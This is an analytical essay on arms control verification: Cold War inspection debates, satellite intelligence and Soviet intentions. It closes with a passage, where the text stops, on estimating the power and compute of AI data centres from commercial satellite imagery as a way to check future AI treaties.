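Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, the United States could have verified that Iraq had disarmed and the war would not have happened. That conclusion is too strong, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade. They also point out that American investigators searched Iraq thoroughly at modest cost after the invasion, but the investigators were working in an occupied country. The case is better evidence that a state without banned weapons can behave just like one hiding them.

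According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They infer that the trade-off caused a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. But a share of spending doesn't show how often fear of exposure decided the outcome.

### What the superpowers were afraid of showing

The CIA wrote in 1951 that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but risk more "sensitive disclosures by the US". It recommended limiting inspections, although it knew this would make cheating easier. In 1959 the Soviet Union proposed increasing inspection in step with disarmament, because inspectors who arrived while a country still had its weapons could harm its security. An American paper of 1963 described another Soviet worry, that inspectors would be a source of authority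 on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control.

These documents show that both governments knew about the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman compare two failed negotiations with two later successes to find out whether the trade-off determined the outcomes.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because inspectors might have discovered warhead designs or the devices that help warheads get past defences. SALT I later succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit the launch of American spy satellites in the years between. However, analysts were already counting Soviet ICBM complexes on film from Corona satellites by 1963, before the freeze was proposed, and Coe and Vaynman's appendix misdates SALT I to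 1979.

Stronger evidence is that the Americans first wanted to limit missiles, which satellites could not count, and then settled for limiting launchers, which they could. But satellites could probably have monitored a freeze on ICBM silos in 1964. According to a footnote in the appendix, the Soviet Union also objected to a freeze because it would have been left behind. By 1972 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States. Better monitoring explains why SALT I limited launchers, but Soviet parity better explains why the agreement came in 1972.

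The other pair is the INF talks of the early 1980s and the treaty of 1987. American second thoughts about inspection are well documented. The CIA wanted no inspectors at all. Officials nicknamed their own "anytime, anywhere" demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet officers ask to see a breakfast cereal factory. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratory had been looking for narrower ways to watch a factory gate since late 1983.

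The Soviet change of mind was more surprising. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspecting troops in Europe, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see how disorganised the Soviet divisions were, which he called "all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections was basically an effort to hide weaknesses. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let Americans inside missile factories, though the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates.

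Coe and Vaynman conclude that both sides had come to see the trade-off as mild. In the model's terms, Soviet leaders had lowered their estimate of *W*. Soviet bases were no less revealing than in 1983, but the new leaders did not regard the army's embarrassment as a danger to the country, and inspections were likely to give Gorbachev better oversight of his own military. The model identifies what had to change before inspectors could come in, but politics in Moscow caused the change.

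### Politics at home

Coe and Vaynman count Nancy Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), among the scholars who see domestic politics as the most serious obstacle to arms control. A president may agree with Moscow on a level of inspection and still fail to get the treaty through the Senate. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves mainly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections exposed nothing except cheating, both governments could accept whatever level the most suspicious hawk demanded.

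This works only if the hawk wants a treaty. Some American demands for inspection were attractive because Moscow would refuse them, and someone who makes a demand for that reason can make another if Moscow accepts.

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about a rival can help governments reach agreements, although political scientists usually treat it as a cause of conflict. She also argues that this uncertainty often comes from upheaval in the rival's domestic politics, such as a new leader or public unrest. She counts a government as uncertain when it sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that its rival has a strong incentive to cheat, but not when it puts the chance at 90 per cent.

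The example from the first section shows how this could work. Mutual restraint is worth 1, arming is worth 0, and restraint while the rival cheats is worth −10. Suppose the exposure from intrusive inspections lowers a deal's value by 0.2, but inspections catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss from 10 to 0.5. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat still prefers to arm, because a deal with inspections is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.55. If a change of leader in the rival state lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, the same deal is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.05, slightly more than arming, whereas a deal without inspections would be worth −4.5.

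Vaynman calls this path risking. On the other path, hedging, two states that have informally restrained themselves become less sure of each other, so they write the limits down and add light reporting. Vaynman's earlier dissertation uses data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. In it, Vaynman finds that both kinds of domestic volatility it examines make an agreement more likely.

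### Treaties as a way to get ahead

Governments may also sign treaties to gain an advantage. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes this aim from disarmament and from stability, which means limiting weapons that make it advantageous to strike first. His main example is the ABM Treaty.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought that American electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 they wanted a 12-site system called Safeguard. The Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund more than the first two sites any time soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low number.

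In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two missile-defense sites each, and the Soviet Union accepted in principle. That summer Congress began to look willing to pay for more sites around the missile fields, and Laird and Packard wanted to withdraw the offer. The United States spent much of 1971 asking for four American sites to one Soviet site, then for two to one. Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would never accept unequal numbers, and the treaty gave each side two.

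Some American officials wanted to ban missile defences entirely, including tests. Both they and Laird's side agreed that a full ban would be easier to verify, but Laird's side preferred to keep the right to test, even at a higher risk of Soviet cheating, so that the United States could build a better system later. The Americans therefore chose a less verifiable treaty over a more verifiable one, which they would have had no reason to do if poor monitoring had been their only obstacle.

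Coe and Vaynman reply that wanting superiority does not rule out a deal, because even governments that want it should prefer to have it cheaply. That is true of a single government, but two governments cannot both be superior, and the terms one finds attractive may be the ones the other refuses.

### Three treaties, three explanations

The 1963 partial test ban left out underground tests because they were harder to monitor from outside. The failure of the talks on underground tests is harder to explain. Both governments had accepted some inspections, and seven visits a year to the sites of tremors would hardly have exposed much more than three. Coe and Vaynman's main model also assumes that a state that complies never appears to be cheating, but the dispute in Geneva was about earthquakes that looked like bomb tests. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain.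 Seismologists had largely solved the problem of telling earthquakes from bomb tests by the late 1960s, but the two governments still did not ban underground tests.

The wish to keep developing warheads explains this better, but it doesn't explain why both governments gave up testing in the atmosphere. Public alarm over fallout probably mattered more there. Vaynman's theory fits the 1963 treaty badly. Under it, rivals who expected the worst of each other should have agreed only to a treaty with intensive monitoring. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was a newcomer, yet the treaty they agreed to did not mention monitoring.

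In 1972, SALT I counted silos and submarine tubes instead of missiles or warheads because satellites could count silos and tubes. Competition between the two sides cannot explain that choice. It also leaves open why both sides signed if each wanted an advantage. Maurer argues that people can expect different things from the same text. American officials who wanted stability got limits at once, while Laird's side got a withdrawal clause and time to improve the technology. Domestic politics also made an agreement easier, because Congress refused to pay for the alternative.

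Vaynman's hedging path would lead to lightly monitored agreements like these. But Brezhnev had been in power since 1964 and Nixon since 1969. Hedging also begins with states that are already holding back, and the Soviet Union had been adding silos as fast as it could.

Domestic politics explains the 1987 INF Treaty much better than new technology does. Satellites still could not keep track of mobile missiles, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty before anyone had built the X-ray machine meant to tell the missiles apart. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides helped to produce the treaty.

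She claims that upheaval helps even when nobody knows what the new leaders want. But the Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and the missile talks collapsed in between. Gorbachev was different because he made concessions, which suggests that the direction of the change mattered as well as the uncertainty it created. An article in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, uses the INF Treaty to show that rivals can reach agreements when relations are tense. Relations were more tense in 1983, though, than in December 1987, when the treaty was signed. By then Gorbachev had abandoned most of the old Soviet position.

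The treaty is hard to explain with a theory of competition, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Maurer notes one possible explanation, that a leader who is weak at home may accept poor terms. But Gorbachev also made a real military gain by getting rid of the Pershing II, which the Soviet Union feared could strike its leaders in Moscow with very little warning.

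### What happens after someone gets caught

Monitoring deters cheating only if a government that detects a violation responds. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that governments usually don't. Her paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. According to Dodge, authoritarian governments break agreements that become inconvenient and rarely face serious consequences, while democratic leaders play violations down because no government likes to tell voters that they are less safe than before.

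One of her examples is Japan, which she says built well beyond the tonnage that the naval treaties of the 1920s allowed. Coe and Vaynman may be right that everybody could see a battleship without inspectors, but in Japan's case that was not enough to keep it within the limits.

Suppose that, in the model, A responds to only two in five of the violations it detects. The limited inspections in the table have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, so B faces only a 20 per cent chance of a response. Deterring B under that deal requires about 31 per cent, so the deal fails even though the chance of detection hasn't changed.

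Later cases partly support Dodge. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty eleven years after it first became suspicious of Russia's 9M729 missile, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation at Krasnoyarsk six years after the radar there was discovered.

Some of her other evidence is weaker. She describes the growth of the Soviet warhead stockpile after 1972 as Moscow taking advantage of American restraint, but SALT I permitted that growth and the United States was adding warheads too. She also says the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, but it allowed research and some testing, as Maurer describes. And the Soviet Union did destroy its INF missiles.

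Enforcement can also mean protecting oneself against a violation rather than forcing the violator to comply. When Harold Brown and Paul Nitze defined adequate and effective verification, they wanted enough warning for the United States to protect itself. Dodge usefully proposes that Congress ask for a list of the most likely violations, and a concrete response to each, before approving a treaty. She also wants American weapons plants ready to resume production and testing, much as the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963.

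She goes further, citing the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control is either impossible or unimportant, because the hostility that makes governments want it also makes it fail. The ABM Treaty is a hard case for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union were still preparing for nuclear war with each other when they signed it. It ruled out a Pentagon plan for thousands of interceptors around American missile silos, although Congress might have refused to pay for them anyway.

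## What seeing the rival changed in beliefs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a government watches its rival to find out whether it is secretly arming. Real governments also want to know what the rival will build next and how it intends to use its weapons. An American official in 1961 could accept that the Soviet Union had almost no ICBMs and still believe that it would soon have hundreds or was planning to attack.

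A photograph of a finished silo is direct evidence of what a rival has, and one of a building site gives a fair idea of what the rival will have in two years. Neither shows much about work the rival hasn't started. To predict that, analysts have to infer intentions from speeches, military writings, past behaviour and the kinds of weapon a government buys.

Muszyński-Sulima argues that reconnaissance satellites calmed the Cold War by replacing each side's fearful guesses with facts. But some of those guesses were about Soviet aims, which had divided American analysts before they had any silos to count. In the late 1959 estimate, most agencies thought Moscow wanted enough missiles for deterrence and a pre-emptive attack. Parkinson and Potter report that the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, objected that Moscow wanted decisive superiority. Roland Inlow of the CIA told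 his director in February 1960 that the estimate was controversial mainly because the agencies could not agree on the Soviet goal.

### Telling Moscow that Washington knew

On 21 October 1961, a month after the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric spoke to a group of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he told them that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He said that the US forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviet Union could launch in that attack, and that provoking such a force would be "an act of self-destruction".

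Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value (quoted in Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). He did not mention satellites or give a number for Soviet missiles.

President Kennedy had read the speech in advance, and his national security adviser had written parts of it. Gilpatric explained its two purposes in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986). One was to convince Moscow that the United States would stand firm over Berlin, where Khrushchev had been demanding a settlement by December. The other was to persuade the NATO allies to build up their conventional forces, which they would be more willing to do if they felt safe from Soviet missiles.

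Khrushchev had dropped his Berlin deadline four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have been the reason. He already knew how few missiles he had, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so in public. Two days after the speech, his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a party congress in Moscow that it was a threat and that it did not frighten the Soviet Union.

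### A plan to strike first

Knowing how few missiles a rival has, and where they are, also makes it easier to attack them. In the summer of 1961 Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, studied what the United States might do if fighting over Berlin escalated. The existing war plan called for using about 3,400 nuclear weapons against military bases and cities in the Soviet Union and its allies, including China. The military estimated that this would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population.

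Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, proposed studying a much smaller surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. He counted at most eight Soviet ICBM sites, with two aiming points each. Adding 46 home bases for bombers gave 62 points to hit in the opening minutes. Another 26 airfields, which bombers would need on the way to America, could wait an hour. He assumed that 21 of the 62 points were close enough to another point for one bomber to attack both:

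62 − 21 = 41 bombers

To get 41 through after losing a quarter on the way, the Air Force would have to send about 55 (41 ÷ 0.75). Kaysen thought the first raid might kill fewer than a million people, and probably not much more than 500,000.

He acknowledged that much could go wrong. The Air Force could then target only four of the eight missile sites. There might be other sites, the bombers might disperse, and submarines might already be at sea. He wanted to give the President a less dreadful option than the existing plan if war came, and he was asking only for further study.

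Kennedy was interested enough to ask questions, which his military adviser, Taylor, passed on for General Thomas Power, the commander of the American bomber force, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. At a meeting on 20 September, Power doubted that the Soviets had only about 20 ICBM pads and wanted to resume U-2 flights to look for more. He also recommended that, if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States strike first once it had located the key targets. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed with Power about the numbers, but in October he defended the existing war plan. Kaysen's alternative went no further, and Burr concludes that Kennedy was more interested in avoiding the use of nuclear weapons altogether.

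American officers were planning to strike first before they had satellite intelligence. According to The American Prospect (1994), they had been preparing plans for a pre-emptive attack since 1957, and some Air Force and CIA leaders expected the United States to have its best chance in late 1963. But nobody could have planned a raid with 41 bombers against 150 launchers without knowing where the launchers were. The intelligence that made Americans less afraid of a Soviet attack also made an American attack look more feasible, which was the danger Soviet officials had seen in Open Skies.

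### A thousand Minutemen

Americans kept building missiles after the missile gap ended, which suggests that fear of falling behind was not their only reason. In the speech that proclaimed American superiority, Gilpatric also announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and a larger production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that could stand ready in its silo for long periods. Three days before the September estimate, Air Force chief of staff LeMay wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* that more long-range nuclear forces were a matter of the highest priority.

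The Air Force first talked about several thousand Minutemen and then asked for 2,000. After months of argument, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Gilpatric recommended 1,000, which made up nearly all of the American ICBM force that SALT I later froze. When Kennedy sent Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg to settle strikes at the missile sites, Air Force officers there persuaded Goldberg to lobby the President for more missiles.

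The new intelligence may have helped McNamara hold the figure at 1,000. But Gilpatric remembered the dispute as mostly about money and the Air Force's fear of losing ground to the Navy. In an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he also recalled that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. If so, they knew this throughout the argument and still settled on a force many times larger than the Soviet one.

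From Moscow this could easily have looked like preparation for a first strike, because the Americans knew they were ahead and were building faster. Better information about Soviet missiles had made Washington more confident, but how Washington used that information gave Soviet leaders reason to be more afraid.

### Did the exposure lead to Cuba?

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. An American U-2 photographed the launch sites that October. Kennedy blockaded the island, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

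The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) connects Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba to the collapse of the missile gap. By the autumn of 1961 Soviet leaders could see that the Americans knew they were ahead and meant to increase their lead. A Soviet source whom the CIA considered reliable reported that by mid-January 1962 Khrushchev had decided to do his best to correct the imbalance by the end of the year. He couldn't build enough ICBMs in time. The CIA expected him to have 60 to 70 by then, and no amount of money would have bought 40 more between spring and autumn. But he had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and 40 launchers for them in Cuba would have raised the number of missiles that could reach the United States by 57 to 67 per cent.

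Later histories give some support to a military motive. According to History News Network, Khrushchev talked to Malinovsky about deterring an invasion of Cuba while in Bulgaria, looking across the Black Sea towards the American missiles in Turkey. Back in Moscow, he argued to Malinovsky for the deployment on strategic grounds. According to The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, a review of the historian Serhii Plokhy's book, Khrushchev wanted both to correct the nuclear imbalance and to protect Fidel Castro. Pagliarini (2021), reviewing the same book, adds that the United States successfully tested the Minuteman that April.

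Khrushchev later gave a different reason for putting missiles in Cuba. In recollections quoted in *John Lewis Gaddis* (2008), he said that he was preoccupied with Cuba's fate after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and that missiles were the logical way to deter another attack. His fear was reasonable, given the assassination plots and covert harassment that Kennedy's government directed at Cuba before the crisis (CWIHP Bulletin, 2024). But he also had a motive for remembering it this way, because Kennedy's promise not to invade let him present a retreat as a success.

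More recent evidence from Soviet archives also weakens the link. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) argues that Khrushchev sent the missiles because he resented American assertiveness in Europe and feared losing Cuba. It also shows that the CIA overestimated his planning when it assumed he knew that the larger missile sites would be impossible to hide from American aircraft. The commander of the Soviet missile forces had told him after visiting Cuba that palm trees would hide them. Soviet officers who flew over the sites in July found the trees 40 to 50 feet (12 to 15 metres) apart, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

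Even the CIA's Soviet source said that Khrushchev wanted to correct the balance mainly because he was frustrated over Berlin. The CIA also thought he was encouraged by what he saw as American timidity at the Bay of Pigs and the Berlin Wall, which had nothing to do with satellites.

The exposure of Soviet weakness probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. He had always known he had few missiles, but until 1961 he could get some of the benefit of a large force by pretending to have one. Once the Americans revealed that he was bluffing, he needed real missiles quickly. This explains his haste better than it explains his choice of Cuba. But satellites did not force Kennedy's government to publicize its lead or keep extending it, and events might have gone differently if it had done neither.

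Ignorance had contributed to the crisis too. The Eisenhower administration had placed missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey while it still believed in the missile gap. Khrushchev could point to these missiles when he asked why he should not do the same in Cuba.

During the crisis, observation gave Kennedy a week to think before Khrushchev knew that the Americans had found the missile sites. His advisers could all see what the Soviets had put in Cuba but disagreed about how much it mattered. Prologue Magazine reports that McNamara said the missiles did "not at all" alter the strategic balance, while the Joint Chiefs thought they did. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric called them an important tactical step that would complicate matters in NATO and Berlin, but not a major strategic move.

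### Counting every silo and missing the plan

After Cuba, American officials could follow the Soviet ICBM force closely, but they badly misjudged how far it would grow. In October 1964 the intelligence agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet launchers for mid-1970. A year later they raised the forecast to between 500 and 800. The actual number was about 1,300.

Interpreters generally found new groups of silos in satellite photographs soon after digging started, and each year's estimate took account of them. But a 1964 forecast for 1970 was mostly about silos that nobody had begun to build. Analysts therefore had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted, and they usually thought the Soviets would accept an inferior force. McNamara told an interviewer in April 1965 that there was no sign the Soviets were trying to build a nuclear force as large as the American one. Embarrassment over the missile gap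 may also have made analysts reluctant to forecast large numbers again.

Soon after the Cuban crisis, Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister who had haggled with Dean over test-ban inspections, reportedly warned the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Such remarks are weak evidence of a country's plans, since diplomats make many that come to nothing, but this one was a better guide to Soviet forces in 1970 than the number of silos in 1964.

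In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s. He found that they had usually been too low, and argued that this disproved the common belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated. His article helped convince critics of détente that the CIA had misunderstood Soviet aims.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let outside critics write their own estimates from the same secret intelligence that the agency's analysts used. The critics became known as Team B and worked in three panels. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel on Soviet objectives, which included Nitze.

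Pipes's panel accepted the satellite counts but complained that CIA analysts concentrated on hardware and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did, as a means of preventing war. The panel relied more on Soviet military writings, Russian history and the scale of the build-up. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

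After 16 years of satellite photography, this was still essentially the objection Walsh had made in 1959. Back then, the Air Force and its opponents had disagreed about both the number of missiles and their purpose. By 1976 everyone accepted the number but they still disagreed about the purpose.

The critics were right that counting silos doesn't reveal their purpose and that earlier forecasts had been too low. But their belief about Soviet aims affected how they read the evidence about weapons. They predicted about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviet Union built fewer than half as many. They found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a way of tracking submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean such a system had been deployed without anyone noticing. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way about unseen missiles in 1960,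 though with more justification.

Hawks could easily read Soviet intentions into facts about capabilities, as they did when the CIA revised its spending figures. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, because it found that the weapons it had already counted cost more to make than it had thought. This was a sign of an inefficient economy, but hawks took the higher share as proof of aggressive aims. They had some grounds, since a government willing to bear that burden evidently cared a great deal about arms, though its motive might have been fear.

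In the early 1990s, a Pentagon contractor interviewed retired Soviet officers, whose accounts suggest that American analysts had tended to exaggerate Soviet aggressiveness. The officers said that the Soviet military prepared to fight a nuclear war even though the country's leaders dreaded one. Satellite photographs of silos and bunkers would have shown these preparations without revealing how the leaders felt about war.

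### The Soviet war scare

Soviet leaders had a good idea of what weapons the United States possessed from American newspapers, congressional hearings, the SALT declarations and their own satellites. Yet in May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the Americans were preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered a worldwide search for warning signs, an operation known by its Russian initials, RYaN.

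Much of what we know about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was working for British intelligence. Moscow told the London office to count lighted windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and to watch for blood drives. Gordievsky said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports helped confirm Moscow's fears.

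The Soviets had reasons for alarm. President Reagan was rearming, had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and had announced a missile defence programme. Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. A 1990 review for President George H. W. Bush treated the danger as very serious, but several later scholars doubt that the Soviet leadership expected an attack that week.

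Satellites could do little to settle such fears. In 1955 aerial photographs could have shown bombers gathering for a surprise attack, but by 1983 a Minuteman crew could fire within minutes, from a silo that looked the same as on any other day. Most Soviet photographic satellites still returned their film in capsules, so the pictures were days old when anyone saw them. The pictures might have shown that NATO was not mobilising its armies, which perhaps kept the scare from getting worse.

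Other satellites watched for the heat of missile launches, and on 26 September 1983 this system falsely indicated that five American missiles were on their way. It had apparently detected sunlight on high clouds rather than rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he believed the Americans would launch far more than five missiles in a real attack.

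Reagan changed his mind about Soviet intentions during these months, but not because of satellite photographs. He had found it hard to believe that anyone could seriously think the United States would strike first. In November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. Gordievsky's reports later reinforced this view.

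### Inspectors and Gorbachev

Inspection might have changed beliefs in a way that satellites had not, because inspectors meet the people they are checking. The Moscow Times collected some inspectors' memories in 2012. George Connell, a Marine colonel and one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, still had "the greatest respect" for the Soviet missile officers he had dealt with. An executive at an American defence company thought that a generation of officers and engineers had learned to understand each other. The Votkinsk post also led to at least half a dozen marriages.

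This is direct evidence that inspectors came to trust particular people, but much weaker evidence about governments. The American agency that ran the programme credited it with "growing trust" between the two countries, but the agency was describing the value of its own work. The Soviet officers who hosted inspectors courteously in Votkinsk did not decide whether Moscow would use force abroad, and the Americans living at the gate had no special knowledge of those decisions.

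The order of events also suggests that inspection did not cause the main change in beliefs. Reagan said in Moscow on 31 May 1988 that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era, before the first INF inspectors arrived in July. By then Gorbachev had accepted unequal cuts and begun withdrawing his army from Afghanistan, and American opinion of the Soviet Union had been improving for several years.

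The next administration was more doubtful, although the baseline inspections had broadly confirmed the Soviet declarations. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Inspection had shown that the Soviet Union was keeping one treaty, but a government that wanted to divide NATO might have kept it too. Scowcroft's doubts faded after Gorbachev let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall later that year without sending in troops.

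Inspection may still have helped indirectly. Gorbachev's willingness to let foreigners into missile bases was a concession after decades of Soviet refusals, and people could draw conclusions from it before inspectors had measured any missiles. If the inspectors had then found large numbers of undeclared SS-20s, his other promises would have been much less credible.

Whatever trust Moscow had did not last. By 2012 the deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, was rejecting American assurances about missile defence, saying "Gorbachev believed, but we don't."

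### Do satellites prevent wars?

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 to see whether reconnaissance satellites affected their chances of getting into military disputes with high casualties. A pair was less likely to have such a dispute when either state had the satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. The difference was statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but it was not necessarily large.

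Their explanation holds even if neither government thinks well of the other. They write for the Lowy Institute that most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but a satellite keeps working even when everyone knows about it. A government planning a surprise attack therefore knows its preparations will probably be seen, and a government that can watch for preparations has less reason to strike first out of fear. They also argue that an advantage both sides can see usually leads to concessions instead of war, because the weaker side knows it would lose.

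The Berlin crisis partly supports this, since Khrushchev gave up his deadline. But Early and Gartzke add that the advantage must be hard to undo, and in 1962 Khrushchev thought he had found a quick way to undo it.

The difficulty with the statistics is that states with satellites are unusual in other ways. For most of the Cold War only the United States, the Soviet Union and China had their own, and all three had nuclear weapons. An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose satellites have no effect at all, and that serious disputes occur once in 1,000 years among pairs of states that nuclear weapons make cautious, and four times in 1,000 years among other pairs. If 80 per cent of the pairs with satellites are of the cautious kind, but only 10 per cent of those without, the expected rates per 1,000 years are:

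- With satellites: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6
- Without satellites: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7

Early and Gartzke associate satellites with 57 per cent fewer serious disputes, but nuclear weapons could explain the whole difference. Their study adjusts for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, which removes some of the problem. However, no statistical adjustment can do much to separate the effects of satellites and nuclear weapons, because hardly any state in those decades had satellites without nuclear weapons. Satellites also did not keep their owners out of wars with weaker states, such as the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The study is reasonable evidence that satellites and fewer serious disputes go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

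In an article written while Russia was massing troops around Ukraine, Gartzke and Early conceded that exposure is not always enough to stop an aggressor. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps for months before the invasion on 24 February 2022, and newspapers around the world printed the pictures. American and British officials concluded that Russia would invade. French and German officials could see the same forces, but many thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing because an invasion would be so damaging to Russia.

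## What could be seen of AI development from outside

Silos suited SALT because they were large, stayed in one place, took more than a year to build and held one missile each. An agreement to limit advanced AI would also need something to count that was big enough to see from outside the country, slow enough to build that rivals got some warning, and closely tied to how capable the resulting AI was.

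Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights. They measure the amount of calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that can draw as much power as a small city. Inference, the use of a finished model, runs on the same kinds of chip.

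Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made an early and detailed comparison with nuclear weapons. He found that the strongest monitoring systems for nuclear treaties had no known major failures. A violation that nobody noticed would not appear in that record, however. Some earlier, weaker systems did fail. For instance, international inspectors repeatedly missed secret nuclear plants because the IAEA had designed its checks around the plants that states declared. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. He was thinking mainly of security features built into chips, and he expected that states might have to disclose where their data centres were. Private researchers have since found and measured many of those sites on their own.

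### Reading a data centre from orbit

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates of the power and compute of large AI data centres. Its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts buy commercial satellite pictures and look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be as large, but it has loading bays and lorries instead. When the analysts read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. The CIA's interpreters had similarly recognised the missile complex at Yur'ya by its resemblance to the test range.

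The fans are useful because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, which must be removed. The analysts use the type of cooling unit and the number and width of its fans to estimate how much heat a building can shed, and from that how much power its computers can use. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for it, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

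These estimates are sometimes wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too much for its size. They now think that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times in five. If they estimate 225 MW, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 160 to 315 MW. That is accurate enough to notice a large site but a poor basis for a numerical ceiling, whereas under SALT analysts could count 308 SS-18 silos.

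Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much can be seen from outside of a data centre in China. Builders began clearing land at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, when a satellite picture showed coloured smears left by spinning fans. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above that building's cooling towers, but not above a second building nearby, which still had a crane over it. Two months later the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August the site had an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment, equal in performance to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

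Data centres resemble missile silos in how long they take to build. Twenty months from bare ground to first operation is close to the 18 months to two years that a Soviet launch complex took.

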